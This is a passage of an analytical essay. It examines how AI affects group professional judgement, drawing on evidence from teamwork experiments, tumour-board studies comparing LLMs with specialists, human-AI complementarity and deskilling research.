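| Pairs without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Individuals with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pairs with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to a person with AI hardly changed average quality, though it may have produced more outstanding proposals. People with AI also reported more enthusiasm and less frustration, so AI doesn't always make people feel worse at work.

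The evaluators also rated how technical each proposal was. Among people working alone without AI, R&D specialists suggested more technical solutions and commercial specialists suggested more market-focused ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Dell'Acqua and colleagues see this as AI helping people reason across specialisms.

They also think AI may stop one member of a pair from dominating. Pairs without AI tended to produce either technical or commercial proposals, while more of the proposals from pairs with AI fell in between. The evidence for this is weak. A statistic that rises when scores form two clusters was 0.564 without AI, just above the usual threshold of about 0.555, and 0.482 with it. Elsewhere the paper describes the proposals from pairs without AI as balanced, which is hard to reconcile with one specialist dominating each pair.

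### Shared understanding or the loss of expert readings

A balanced proposal could mean that an R&D specialist has learned to think about what customers will buy, or that GPT-4 wrote about both the technology and the market and the specialist left the text alone. In a substantial share of the proposals, more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI almost unchanged. Dell'Acqua and colleagues rightly say that people may keep a sentence after questioning it carefully, but one would still expect some trace of an expert's background to remain, and on this measure none did.

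A balanced proposal could reflect shared understanding only if it came from a pair, because people working alone had no colleague to share it with. Even then, it can't show whether the two specialists know where they still differ.

A simple calculation shows why the differences between experts are worth keeping. Suppose two specialists each estimate a product's sales, their errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between those errors is $\rho$. If they average their estimates, the variance of the error is

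$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

Suppose that without AI, each specialist's error variance is $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho = 0.2$. The error variance of their averaged judgment is then 0.60. If AI lowers $\sigma^2$ to 0.8 but raises $\rho$ to 0.8, the result is 0.72. The pair does worse even though each specialist is more accurate, because they share more mistakes and so correct fewer of each other's.

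The numbers are invented, and pairs at Procter & Gamble didn't get worse with AI. But pairs with AI did only slightly better than individuals with AI, as one would expect if a second expert adds less once both use the same system. The result fits equally well with Dell'Acqua and colleagues' explanation that each additional team member, human or AI, contributes less than the one before.

Other findings suggest that people lose something when they work with AI. In the Procter & Gamble study, everyone produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The ideas people chose with AI were still better, because all five were better to begin with. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, reports a Penn State experiment that compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI. The people with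 AI produced more, but the human pairs had more diverse ideas, and the benefit of a human partner grew over time. Variety is valuable in itself in creative tasks like these, but in a case conference, varied readings are useful only if they help the group notice what is happening to the child.

Suppose that the night before Owen's conference, all four professionals draft their reports with the same AI. The teacher's report now includes a sensible paragraph on multiple sclerosis, and the doctor's has one on school attendance. All four reports are balanced, they agree, and none mentions what bothered the social worker. The group could take the agreement as four independent opinions, even though most of each report came from the same AI.

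Researchers could distinguish shared understanding from the loss of expert readings by collecting more than the finished document.

| What to collect | Signs of shared understanding | Signs that expert readings have disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Each specialist's private view, before and after | Some differences remain, and each can describe the other's view | The views match, and neither can say what the other might doubt |
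| The pair's conversation | They correct each other from their own knowledge | They mostly discuss how to word the AI's text |
| The history of the text | The balance comes from passages they wrote or changed | The balance comes from passages they left alone |
| The effect of a fact only one of them knows | It changes the proposal | The proposal stays the same |

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) offers a way to collect the private views. Participants chose a response to a moral dilemma and explained their reasons. They then discussed the dilemma with human peers or with a supportive or contrarian AI teammate, and chose and explained again. Researchers could use this method with specialists and also ask each one to predict the other's answer.

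The Procter & Gamble team recorded every exchange with the AI and transcribed what the pairs said to each other, so it already has much of the material needed to study the conversations and how the text developed. It could count how often an R&D specialist told a commercial colleague that an idea wouldn't work, and compare the 126 pairs that had AI with the 115 that didn't.

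## When the AI's judgement may be better than the group's

Losing a group's own interpretation matters less if the AI's is better. A woman with lung cancer wants the treatment most likely to help her. If an AI identifies that treatment more often than the tumour board does, she has little reason to care whether the board still interprets her case itself. She might reasonably be angry if its members overruled better advice to keep doing so.

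### The argument for deferring

At full strength, the argument goes like this:

1. For some kinds of case, the AI's judgements are better than the group's.
2. Better judgements serve the patient or client better.
3. When the group revises the AI's judgements, it adds more error than it removes.
4. For these cases, the group should therefore adopt the AI's judgement, even if its members' own evidence and reasons no longer shape the result.

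Professionals already defer to machines on smaller questions. A tumour board, for example, doesn't recount the blood cells that a laboratory machine has counted. The board exists for the patient's sake, and one view is that its members' interpretation is worth protecting only as far as it leads to better care.

The argument allows for the AI to make mistakes. A group that defers will sometimes follow bad advice it would otherwise have corrected, but it will avoid a larger number of mistakes from overruling good advice. The third premise is needed because, without it, the group could take the AI's recommendation, improve it wherever a member knew better, and do better than either the group or the AI alone.

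### Whether the AI's recommendations are better

The most favourable evidence for the first premise comes from *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 cases from the lung cancer board at the University Hospital of Split, Croatia. The board decided half the cases before its members knew about the study, and half after they learned that researchers would compare their decisions with an AI's. GPT-5-Thinking and a DeepSeek model each received the documents doctors had prepared for the meeting, without the patient's name or the board's conclusion, and recommended scans, tissue tests and treatment.

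Two lung cancer specialists from other hospitals graded the models' answers and the board's decisions from 1 to 5. They graded separately, without labels showing which was which, and then settled their differences by discussion.

| Average grade | Before the board knew | After the board knew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking, mean of three separate grades | 4.90 | 4.79 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, overall usefulness | 4.82 | 4.50 |
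| DeepSeek, mean of three separate grades | 4.56 | 4.54 |
| DeepSeek, overall usefulness | 4.18 | 4.16 |
| Board, overall grade | 4.14 | 4.34 |

The paper mainly compares the first row with the last, and GPT-5-Thinking leads by 0.76 and 0.45 points. But the AI's figure averages its grades for scans, tissue tests and treatment, while the board received a single grade for its whole decision. The AI's grade for overall usefulness is a closer match. On that grade, GPT-5-Thinking leads by 0.68 points in the first half and 0.16 in the second, where the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. DeepSeek is level with the board in the first half and behind it in the second.

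The graders also disagreed about the board. Before their discussion, they gave its decision the same grade in only 31% of cases, and their average grades for it were 4.26 and 3.30, a larger gap than the AI's lead. The final grades were close to the more lenient grader's, however, so harsh marking of the board probably doesn't explain the result. The format of the answers might explain it, because the models wrote under fixed headings and cited guidelines, and a grader could often have guessed which answer came from an AI. Viculin and colleagues also acknowledge that a full checklist may score well on scales like these.

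GPT-5-Thinking received a low grade (1 or 2) for treatment or usefulness in three of the 100 cases, and DeepSeek in 16. In one case, a model recommended immunotherapy for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot without discussing the danger. The paper gives no comparable count of the board's worst decisions, so it can't show whether the models or the board make dangerous mistakes more often, which matters more than a fraction of a point in the average grade. Even so, the results make it plausible that a 2025 model costing less than one US cent per case could write recommendations that specialists consider at least as good as a competent board's.

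*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a study in Mainz, Germany, tested two much weaker models, which did much worse. They ran on an ordinary laptop so that patients' data never left the hospital. The ethics committee required the board to decide on each of the 17 patients before seeing the models' advice, a form of cognitive forcing. The committee allowed the board to change its recommendation only if the advice revealed something that the members had overlooked or misjudged.

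The board changed its recommendation for one of the 17 patients, adding an examination after a model pointed out an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. With so few patients, the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. Board members also rated whether each model's advice could harm the patient, and they flagged a possible hazard in 27% of ratings for one model and 17% for the other. Several members rated each answer, so these figures don't mean that 27% of patients would have been in danger. The second model's figure may be lower partly because it gave no clear treatment recommendation for seven patients and asked for more tests.

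Deferring to these two models would have been reckless, but one of them identified something that a board of about 11 specialists had missed. An AI can therefore be worth consulting even if it is far worse than the group overall.

All of these models are older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what AI can't do. In October 2026, Revell reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a new system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That supports the first premise for a patient whose alternative is a generalist. A tumour board is harder to outperform because its members are specialists and can correct each other.

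### Why agreement with a board is a poor measure

Most research on AI in tumour boards measures how often the AI agrees with the board, rather than whether its judgement is better. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies, 29 of which compared an AI's recommendations with a board's actual decisions. Another review, *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, found agreement rates from 16% to 100%.

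These figures can't support the argument for deferring, because they treat the board's decisions as correct. Suppose a board chooses the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients. An AI that copies all its decisions agrees with it 100% of the time but is right about only 80 patients, while an AI that is right about every patient agrees with it only 80% of the time. The better AI scores lower because each of its 20 improvements on the board's decisions counts as an error.

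Something like this happened in Hyderabad, India, where a board and a GPT model considered 106 patients in parallel. According to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, they agreed fully on the main question in 54.7% of cases and partly in 33%. Where they agreed partly, the assessors preferred the AI's recommendation in 21 cases and the board's in 14. The agreement score took a point off the AI in all 35. (A split of 21 to 14 could easily be chance, so this is no proof that the AI was better.)

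A larger study, *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026), covers 300 patients with colorectal cancer in Ankara. Gemini 2.5 received each patient's details and the full treatment guidelines of the US National Cancer Institute. It chose the same broad type of treatment as the tumor board for 85% of patients. Two senior doctors then judged its detailed recommendations without knowing which model had written them. They found that 81.7% fully matched the board's decision and 83.7% were safe.

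The two doctors sat on the board whose decisions they were using as the standard. Their category for disagreement also did not separate recommendations that conflicted with the board's from those that were clinically inappropriate. If they considered every full match safe, they must have considered only six of the other 55 recommendations safe. The other 49 may have been risky, but doctors inclined to see any departure from their own decisions as a risk would have produced similar numbers.

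The measured agreement between an AI and a board also depends on how much detail is compared. In *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 95.2% agreement on pancreatic cancer, but they compared only the broad type of initial management, and the figure covers only the 125 of 269 cases with complete information. In *Precision oncology meets Generative AI*, two reviewers compared ChatGPT-5's advice on a rare digestive tumour with a board's in five respects, and it matched perfectly in 52.5% of cases. Only four of the 31 studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed consistently separated minor disagreements from serious ones, so in the others a slightly different dose could count the same as the wrong operation.

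They also found higher agreement on common cancers with clear guidelines, such as breast and prostate cancer, than on rare ones such as sarcoma. AI may be worse at hard cases, but specialists also disagree with each other more about them. Without knowing how often a second board would have agreed with the first, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the AI.

Newer models have the same problem. In *OpenTumorBoard*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) transcribed discussions of 611 patients from tumour board recordings that hospitals and others had put on YouTube. They asked 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to simulate entire meetings from the case summary and slides. The best one, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 2.78 out of 5 for matching the real boards' conclusions. GPT-5-Thinking's grades in Split look far better, but the two aren't directly comparable, because specialists in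 Split scored quality, whereas an LLM scored these answers for their resemblance to what the board decided. A good treatment plan that differed from the board's would score badly in *OpenTumorBoard* but well in Split.

Agreement between an AI and a board also can't show whether the AI improves the discussion. The AI may be adding nothing to what the board already thinks, or the board may have started copying the AI. Testing whether the AI helps requires comparing the board's decisions with and without it.

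### Whether better recommendations help the patient

The second premise still needs testing, because these studies called a recommendation "better" if experts preferred it on paper, and none of them tracked whether patients lived longer.

Studies that look back at old records can make a tumour board's advice seem more effective than randomised trials do. Molecular tumour boards match drugs to the genetic changes in a patient's tumour, and *Molecular Tumor Boards clinical impact on patient care and structural features* (2026) combined 78 studies of patients who received the treatments these boards recommended. In randomised trials, the treatments reduced the rate of cancer progression by 27% and the death rate by an estimated 13%, though the range of uncertainty for the death rate just included no difference. Studies that looked back at old records, which are weaker evidence, put the reduction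 in the death rate at 38%, almost three times as large. Most comparisons of AI with tumour boards also look back at old records.

The argument for deferring to the AI requires evidence that its advice would help patients more than the Split board's. If expert grades can't establish this, they can't establish that the board's advice would help more either. A defender of deferring can fairly point this out, but it doesn't supply the evidence the argument needs.

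### Whether people make the AI's advice worse

The usual safeguard is to have specialists review the AI's recommendations. ASCO AI in Oncology (2026), in *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making*, quotes the view that such oversight is "mandatory" before an LLM's output informs a team's decision. According to the third premise, this safeguard does more harm than good once the AI's judgement is better than that of the people checking it.

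What the safeguard's supporters hope for is complementarity, in which people and an AI do better together than either does alone. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, define it for a collaboration that unfolds over time:

$$r(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t}) > \max\big(r(x_t, a_t^{H}, \varnothing; \tau_{<t}),\ r(x_t, \varnothing, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t})\big)$$

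Here $r$ is the value of the result, $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and $a_t^{H}$ and $a_t^{AI}$ are what the person and the AI do. The symbol $\varnothing$ means that one of them does nothing, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that has happened between them before step $t$. The history matters because a person whom the AI has misled may later ignore its good advice.

Complementarity, where people and an AI together outperform either alone, is uncommon. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The combinations beat people alone by a Hedges' $g$ of 0.64 (roughly the number of standard deviations between the two averages), but fell short of the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.23.

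The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than either ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own ($g = -0.54$). One research team tested both situations with the same study design and an equally accurate AI.

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
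| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI, while people who are bad at it are not.

A little algebra shows how demanding this is. Suppose the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases. People correct a share $c$ of its wrong answers and spoil a share $d$ of its right ones. Together they beat the AI only if

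$$(1-a)\,c > a\,d, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{c}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

To improve on an AI that is right 73% of the time, people must correct its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they change its right answers to wrong ones. The bird-watchers managed this, correcting at least 17 of every 27 wrong answers. If the AI is right 94% of the time, the ratio has to be almost 16. So a board whose revisions improved the answers of last year's model could make the answers of a more accurate model worse next year, even if its members were just as skilled.

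The formula counts all mistakes as equally serious, but in medicine they aren't. If letting through a dangerous recommendation is ten times as bad as spoiling a good one, the required ratio falls from almost 16 to 1.6. A board might well achieve that if it overruled the AI only for specific dangers, such as an aneurysm that the recommendation didn't account for. The third premise is therefore a much stronger reason against general second-guessing than against a narrow veto.

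Most of the 2024 evidence predates LLMs, but the same pattern appears in research on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People working with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

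Other work suggests that the losses aren't inevitable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate. When an AI's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right, the people it advised were more likely to beat both the AI's score and their own score without it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments have made it hard for people to learn how to work with an AI. That is encouraging for tasks with quick feedback. But a tumour board may wait years to find out whether it was right to overrule a recommendation, and even then it won't know what the other treatment would have done.

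These tasks also differ from a tumour board in what the people involved know. The person and the AI judged the same hotel review or bird photograph, so the person had little to contribute except another opinion. A board's members have examined the patient and may know things the file leaves out. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team can also reach an answer that neither side first proposed, which is more likely when each side knows something different.

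None of the tumour-board studies described here tested the third premise directly. Viculin and colleagues did not show the board the AI's recommendations. Buhr and colleagues did, but only after the board had decided, so their study covers an AI correcting a board but not the reverse.

### Objections and the defender's replies

In Split, the AI read reports in which radiologists and pathologists had already explained what the scans and tissue samples showed. It never saw a scan, so people had done much of the interpreting before it began. The argument for deferring to the AI can still hold, because it concerns only the last step, from the file to the recommendation. A hospital could keep the specialists who examine patients and write reports, and let the AI make the recommendation. This is the kind of division of labour that did better in the 2026 analysis. I expect it would work only as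 long as the reports stayed good. Specialists who no longer hear their colleagues' questions might stop including the details that answer them.

Another objection is that the best treatment depends on what the patient values. A woman with throat cancer might have a 60% chance of being alive in five years if surgeons remove her voice box, and a 50% chance with radiotherapy, which would leave her able to speak. Radiotherapy is the better choice if she values life without her voice less than five-sixths as much as life with it, and more medical knowledge can't settle whether she does. Konzmann and colleagues describe studies in which the AI disagreed with the board because it lacked information about a patient's frailty or what the local hospital could offer.

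The defender replies that the board doesn't know how much the woman values her voice either, unless someone asks her. Her answer can then go into the file, or the AI can set out both options with their odds and leave the choice to her. This is a good reply, because a board that guesses at its patients' wishes has no advantage over an AI that does the same. But it supports a narrower conclusion, that the board may defer to the AI about how likely each outcome is. The choice between those outcomes is still the patient's.

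Facts that come out only in discussion are harder to deal with. In one of the meetings that Li and colleagues transcribed, someone proposed more radiotherapy for a man with prostate cancer. The radiation oncologist then pointed out that the patient had already received 71.8 gray, a large dose, in the same area. The board dropped the proposal and, after 32 turns of discussion, agreed to monitor him instead. An AI working from a file that omitted the earlier dose might have confidently recommended the radiotherapy.

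In the hidden-profile experiments, groups often failed to use what only one member knew. This supports a defender of the AI who would say that meetings are an unreliable way to bring out facts. She would add that the dose should have been in the file. However, the small models in Mainz sometimes failed to account for earlier radiotherapy even when it was in the documents. A stronger model would probably do better, but it still couldn't use a fact that nobody had written down because nobody knew it mattered, like the Sunday injections in Owen's case.

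The AI could question each specialist before making its recommendation. That would meet much of the objection, but it would leave the defender with a much weaker claim than the original. If one doctor's answer can still change the recommendation, the members have handed over only the weighing of the evidence.

The last objection is that a group that only approves the AI's advice can't catch its errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways human checking fails. For example, people become less vigilant after seeing many accurate outputs and fail to step in when a case is unfamiliar to the AI, so a board that has approved 94 sound recommendations is badly prepared to notice six unsound ones.

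The defender can agree completely that ratifying is the worst arrangement, because it takes the time of a meeting without providing the protection, and use this to argue for open delegation. She would have the hospital openly delegate routine cases to the AI and send the board only those in which the AI's confidence is low. The board would also decide a random sample of the other cases without seeing the AI's answers, so that someone could compare its decisions with the AI's. If 6% of the AI's recommendations were seriously wrong, a sample of 50 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% were seriously wrong, the sample would have to be about 300 to have the same chance.

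This is better than ratifying, but it relies on the AI's confidence being low when it is wrong, and on the specialists recognising a serious error when the sample contains one. The tumour-board studies haven't shown either. Recognising errors may also become harder for the specialists as they decide fewer cases themselves.

A lung cancer board therefore has good reason to take a strong model's recommendation seriously, and to ask for a specific reason before departing from it, but not yet to stop deliberating. Owen's conference has much less reason to stop. Cancer specialists have guidelines, shared terms and, eventually, survival figures, whereas the four professionals have no guideline for interpreting a child's missed Mondays and may never learn whether they were right about his father. Without some way of finding out whose readings of such families are accurate, nobody can establish even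 the first premise for them. If someone did find a way, and the AI's readings proved more accurate, the social worker's wish to interpret the case herself would be a poor reason to ignore the AI.

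## Whether professionals can still check the reading and answer for it

Suppose Owen's conference accepts an AI's reading that he stays at home to look after his mother. Four months later a hospital treats him for a broken wrist, and the social worker has to explain to an inquiry why the group thought he was safe on Sunday nights. She can answer for the reading, even though it was wrong, if she can say what she saw, what she doubted and what settled her doubts. Saying only that the AI's page looked sensible would not answer the inquiry's question, though she may still get the blame.

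A simple argument that AI will put more professionals in that position rests on four claims, each only partly true: professionals must be able to check a reading to answer for it, checking takes skill, skill takes practice, and AI removes the practice.

### Answering for something one can't check

A tumour board can justify trusting a laboratory's blood cell count without repeating it, because someone calibrates the machine and a technician investigates odd results. The laboratory is responsible for the count, so the board has to answer only for its decision to rely on it. A case conference could justify relying on an AI in the same way if it disclosed this and knew how often the AI was right about such families. Nobody has that figure, so Owen's conference has to be able to check the AI's reading for itself.

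Checking can also take less skill than interpreting. If the AI writes that Owen never missed a Monday before the spring, the teacher only has to open the register. But to check whether caring for his mother explains the bruise, she needs to know how a nine-year-old might hurt himself helping an adult out of a bath, and how a frightened child behaves when his father's name comes up. She would need much the same knowledge to form her own reading.

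### How practical wisdom might wear away

In the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026, Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues set out a theory of how people lose such knowledge. They write about managers, but most of the theory could apply to social workers. It concerns phronesis, a Greek word for practical wisdom, which people build up through experience, reflection and dealing with others. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes the process they call "epistemic de-skilling", in which people gradually lose knowledge-related abilities because they hand too much of their thinking to generative AI. This is most likely when a manager is very short of time and uses AI as a shortcut. She stops asking questions, seeking other views and learning from the people involved. She then understands the next problem less well and has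 more reason to ask the AI again.

According to the theory, having to explain and defend decisions can also reverse the effect, so that AI could improve a manager's judgement. AI systems often struggle to explain their answers. A manager who knows she will have to justify her decision must work out the missing reasons herself, which makes her think harder about the decision and its consequences.

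This theoretical model doesn't measure how often either process occurs. The more hopeful process depends on people noticing gaps in an AI's explanation, but current models produce fluent reasons for almost anything. Social workers also tend to have both too little time and a duty to justify what they do, so it isn't clear which process would prevail.

Writing notes is one place where social workers might lose this practice. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), a law firm's comment on the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, cites Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, who says time spent on notes can be a chance to reflect on a case. James Arrowsmith, a partner at the firm, replies that a social worker typing up notes in the evening, exhausted by a large caseload, won't be reflecting much. If so, using AI for those notes would take away little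 practice.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after, when the doctors were using it for other patients. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

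Critics have offered several other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking at the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

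*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the patients differed between the two periods and that other outcomes didn't fall significantly. Both objections are weaker than they sound. The later group included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the main result, though this could just about be chance. More reassuringly, the doctors found advanced adenomas as often as before.

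In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation", because a doctor who leaves the spotting to an AI may pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this safe as long as hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI switched off and measure performance separately with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

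A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*).

| Examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
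| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' remaining gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69. The Norwegian result therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but does not rule out a smaller one.

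Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors may have picked up a habit, such as waiting for the AI to mark something, that would have faded once they stopped using it. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they mostly ignored it, they kept practising finding polyps themselves. Neither explanation would do much to reassure a workplace that plans to keep using AI, because its staff would be more like the Polish doctors.

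Other results are more encouraging. *Reply to Henry and East*, by the researchers who ran a long colonoscopy study, reports no evidence of de-skilling and suggests that some doctors may have learned from the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though it studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the medical evidence in October and concluded that the studies showing harm from reliance on AI are too few or too weakly designed to show how large or lasting it is.

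A decline in skill is also easier to notice in colonoscopy than in social work. A hospital can count the adenomas found each month, and a laboratory confirms what they are. No monthly figure would fall if social workers became 20% worse at reading families.

### A quarter of an hour with an AI

Experiments on reading test a skill a little closer to interpretation. In one of the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people answered five reading-comprehension questions with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had used the AI got 76% of the last three right, compared with 89% for those who hadn't. They also skipped more questions or answered them too fast to have read the text (8% against 1%), so up to about half of the gap may come from people who didn't try.

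In a larger experiment with fractions, the gap was smaller, 71% against 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, and those who had asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

Thirteen minutes is too short for anyone to lose the ability to read. The people without AI had just practised on five questions, while the others may have missed that practice or lost patience when the AI was removed without warning. The result still matters for meetings, because if the chair of Owen's conference puts the AI's page away halfway through and asks everyone to think for themselves, they may think less well than if they had never seen it.

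The wider evidence is mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which secondary-school students practised mathematics with an AI and then did worse without it, though an AI tutor designed to guide them largely prevented this. Another study found that AI help improved people's performance while they were using it, but detected neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting gain.

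### Whether experts are harder to mislead

If skill protects people from bad advice, experts should follow it less often than laypeople. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) with 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople, who judged whether a tutor had praised a student well, for instance by praising effort rather than talent. GPT-4 gave them advice with or without reasons, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right 80% of the time. The table averages results across the four versions of the AI's advice.

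| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Laypeople, no AI | Laypeople, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 52% | 70% | 54% | 80% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 72% | 71% | 75% |

The tutors followed wrong advice less often than the laypeople, but they also rejected more good advice. A measure called $d'$ separates general distrust from real checking. If $H$ is the share of cases in which people agree with the AI when it is right, and $F$ is the share in which they agree when it is wrong, then

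$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad scores zero. With AI, both groups score about 0.4, so the tutors were more suspicious than the laypeople but no better at checking. Without AI, when people agreed or disagreed with a verdict they couldn't see, both groups score about 0.65. Seeing the verdict made people more accurate overall, because it was usually right, but their own judgement did less to separate its good answers from its bad ones. (These scores come from group averages, so they are rough.)

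The tutors were no better than the laypeople at the task, so the experiment can't show what effect real expertise would have. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and everyone had just taken the same short training. The experiment does show that a job title is poor evidence that someone can check an AI's work.

### How much skill to keep in reserve

An organisation that relies on an AI may have good reasons to let its staff's skill decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its people able to find errors while an automated checker does most of the checking. The better the checker, the less each unit of human skill adds while the checker is running, so the organisation pays for less practice. In the paper's illustration, the organisation with the weakest checker finds 86.8% of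 errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails, compared with 99.3% and 21.5% for the organisation with the best checker.

These figures come from assumptions about costs, not from a real workplace. But nobody in the model is lazy or careless, and the loss of skill follows from sensible budgeting. Retraining people after the failure comes too late. If staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes effect in the fourth month, the starting stock $K_0$ must survive three rounds of loss. To have at least 1 unit left, the organisation needs

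$$K_0 \times 0.9^3 \geq 1, \quad \text{so} \quad K_0 \geq 1.372.$$

In the model, everyone knows when the checker has failed. But an AI that misreads Owen's family would keep producing confidently worded pages, so nobody would know to fall back on their own judgement.

Some professions require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe American rules that require nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay active, and airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. They also cite research in which pilots who relied on automation retained their manual control skills better than the thinking skills needed to fly by hand. If the same is true of other work, interpretation is the kind of skill that most needs practice. A council could ask each social worker to write some case notes unaided every month,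 though no study shows how many would be enough.

### Who takes the blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with about 1,800 people, in which participants tended to place responsibility for errors on the human rather than the AI. Participants imagined that a two-member team at a bank had made an error with loans, such as turning down applicants unfairly. The story didn't reveal which member had caused the error. Participants then rated one human member's responsibility from 0 to 100. That member was either themselves or someone else, and the fourth experiment included both versions.

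| Average responsibility of the human member | Partner was a person | Partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rating oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Rating someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |

People assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned others, whether the teammate was an AI or a person. But working with an AI raised the share they assigned themselves by about ten points, to the level they assigned a stranger who worked with a person. Across all four experiments, the increase ranged from 7 to 14 points. Nyilasy and colleagues found that the increase depended on autonomy. Participants saw the AI as acting within limits that others had set, so the person seemed to be the one who could have acted differently.

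Participants faced no consequences for admitting responsibility because the bank was imaginary. A real loan officer facing legal action might well blame the software. The experiments also didn't test whether people who feel more responsible check the AI's work more carefully, as an employer would hope.

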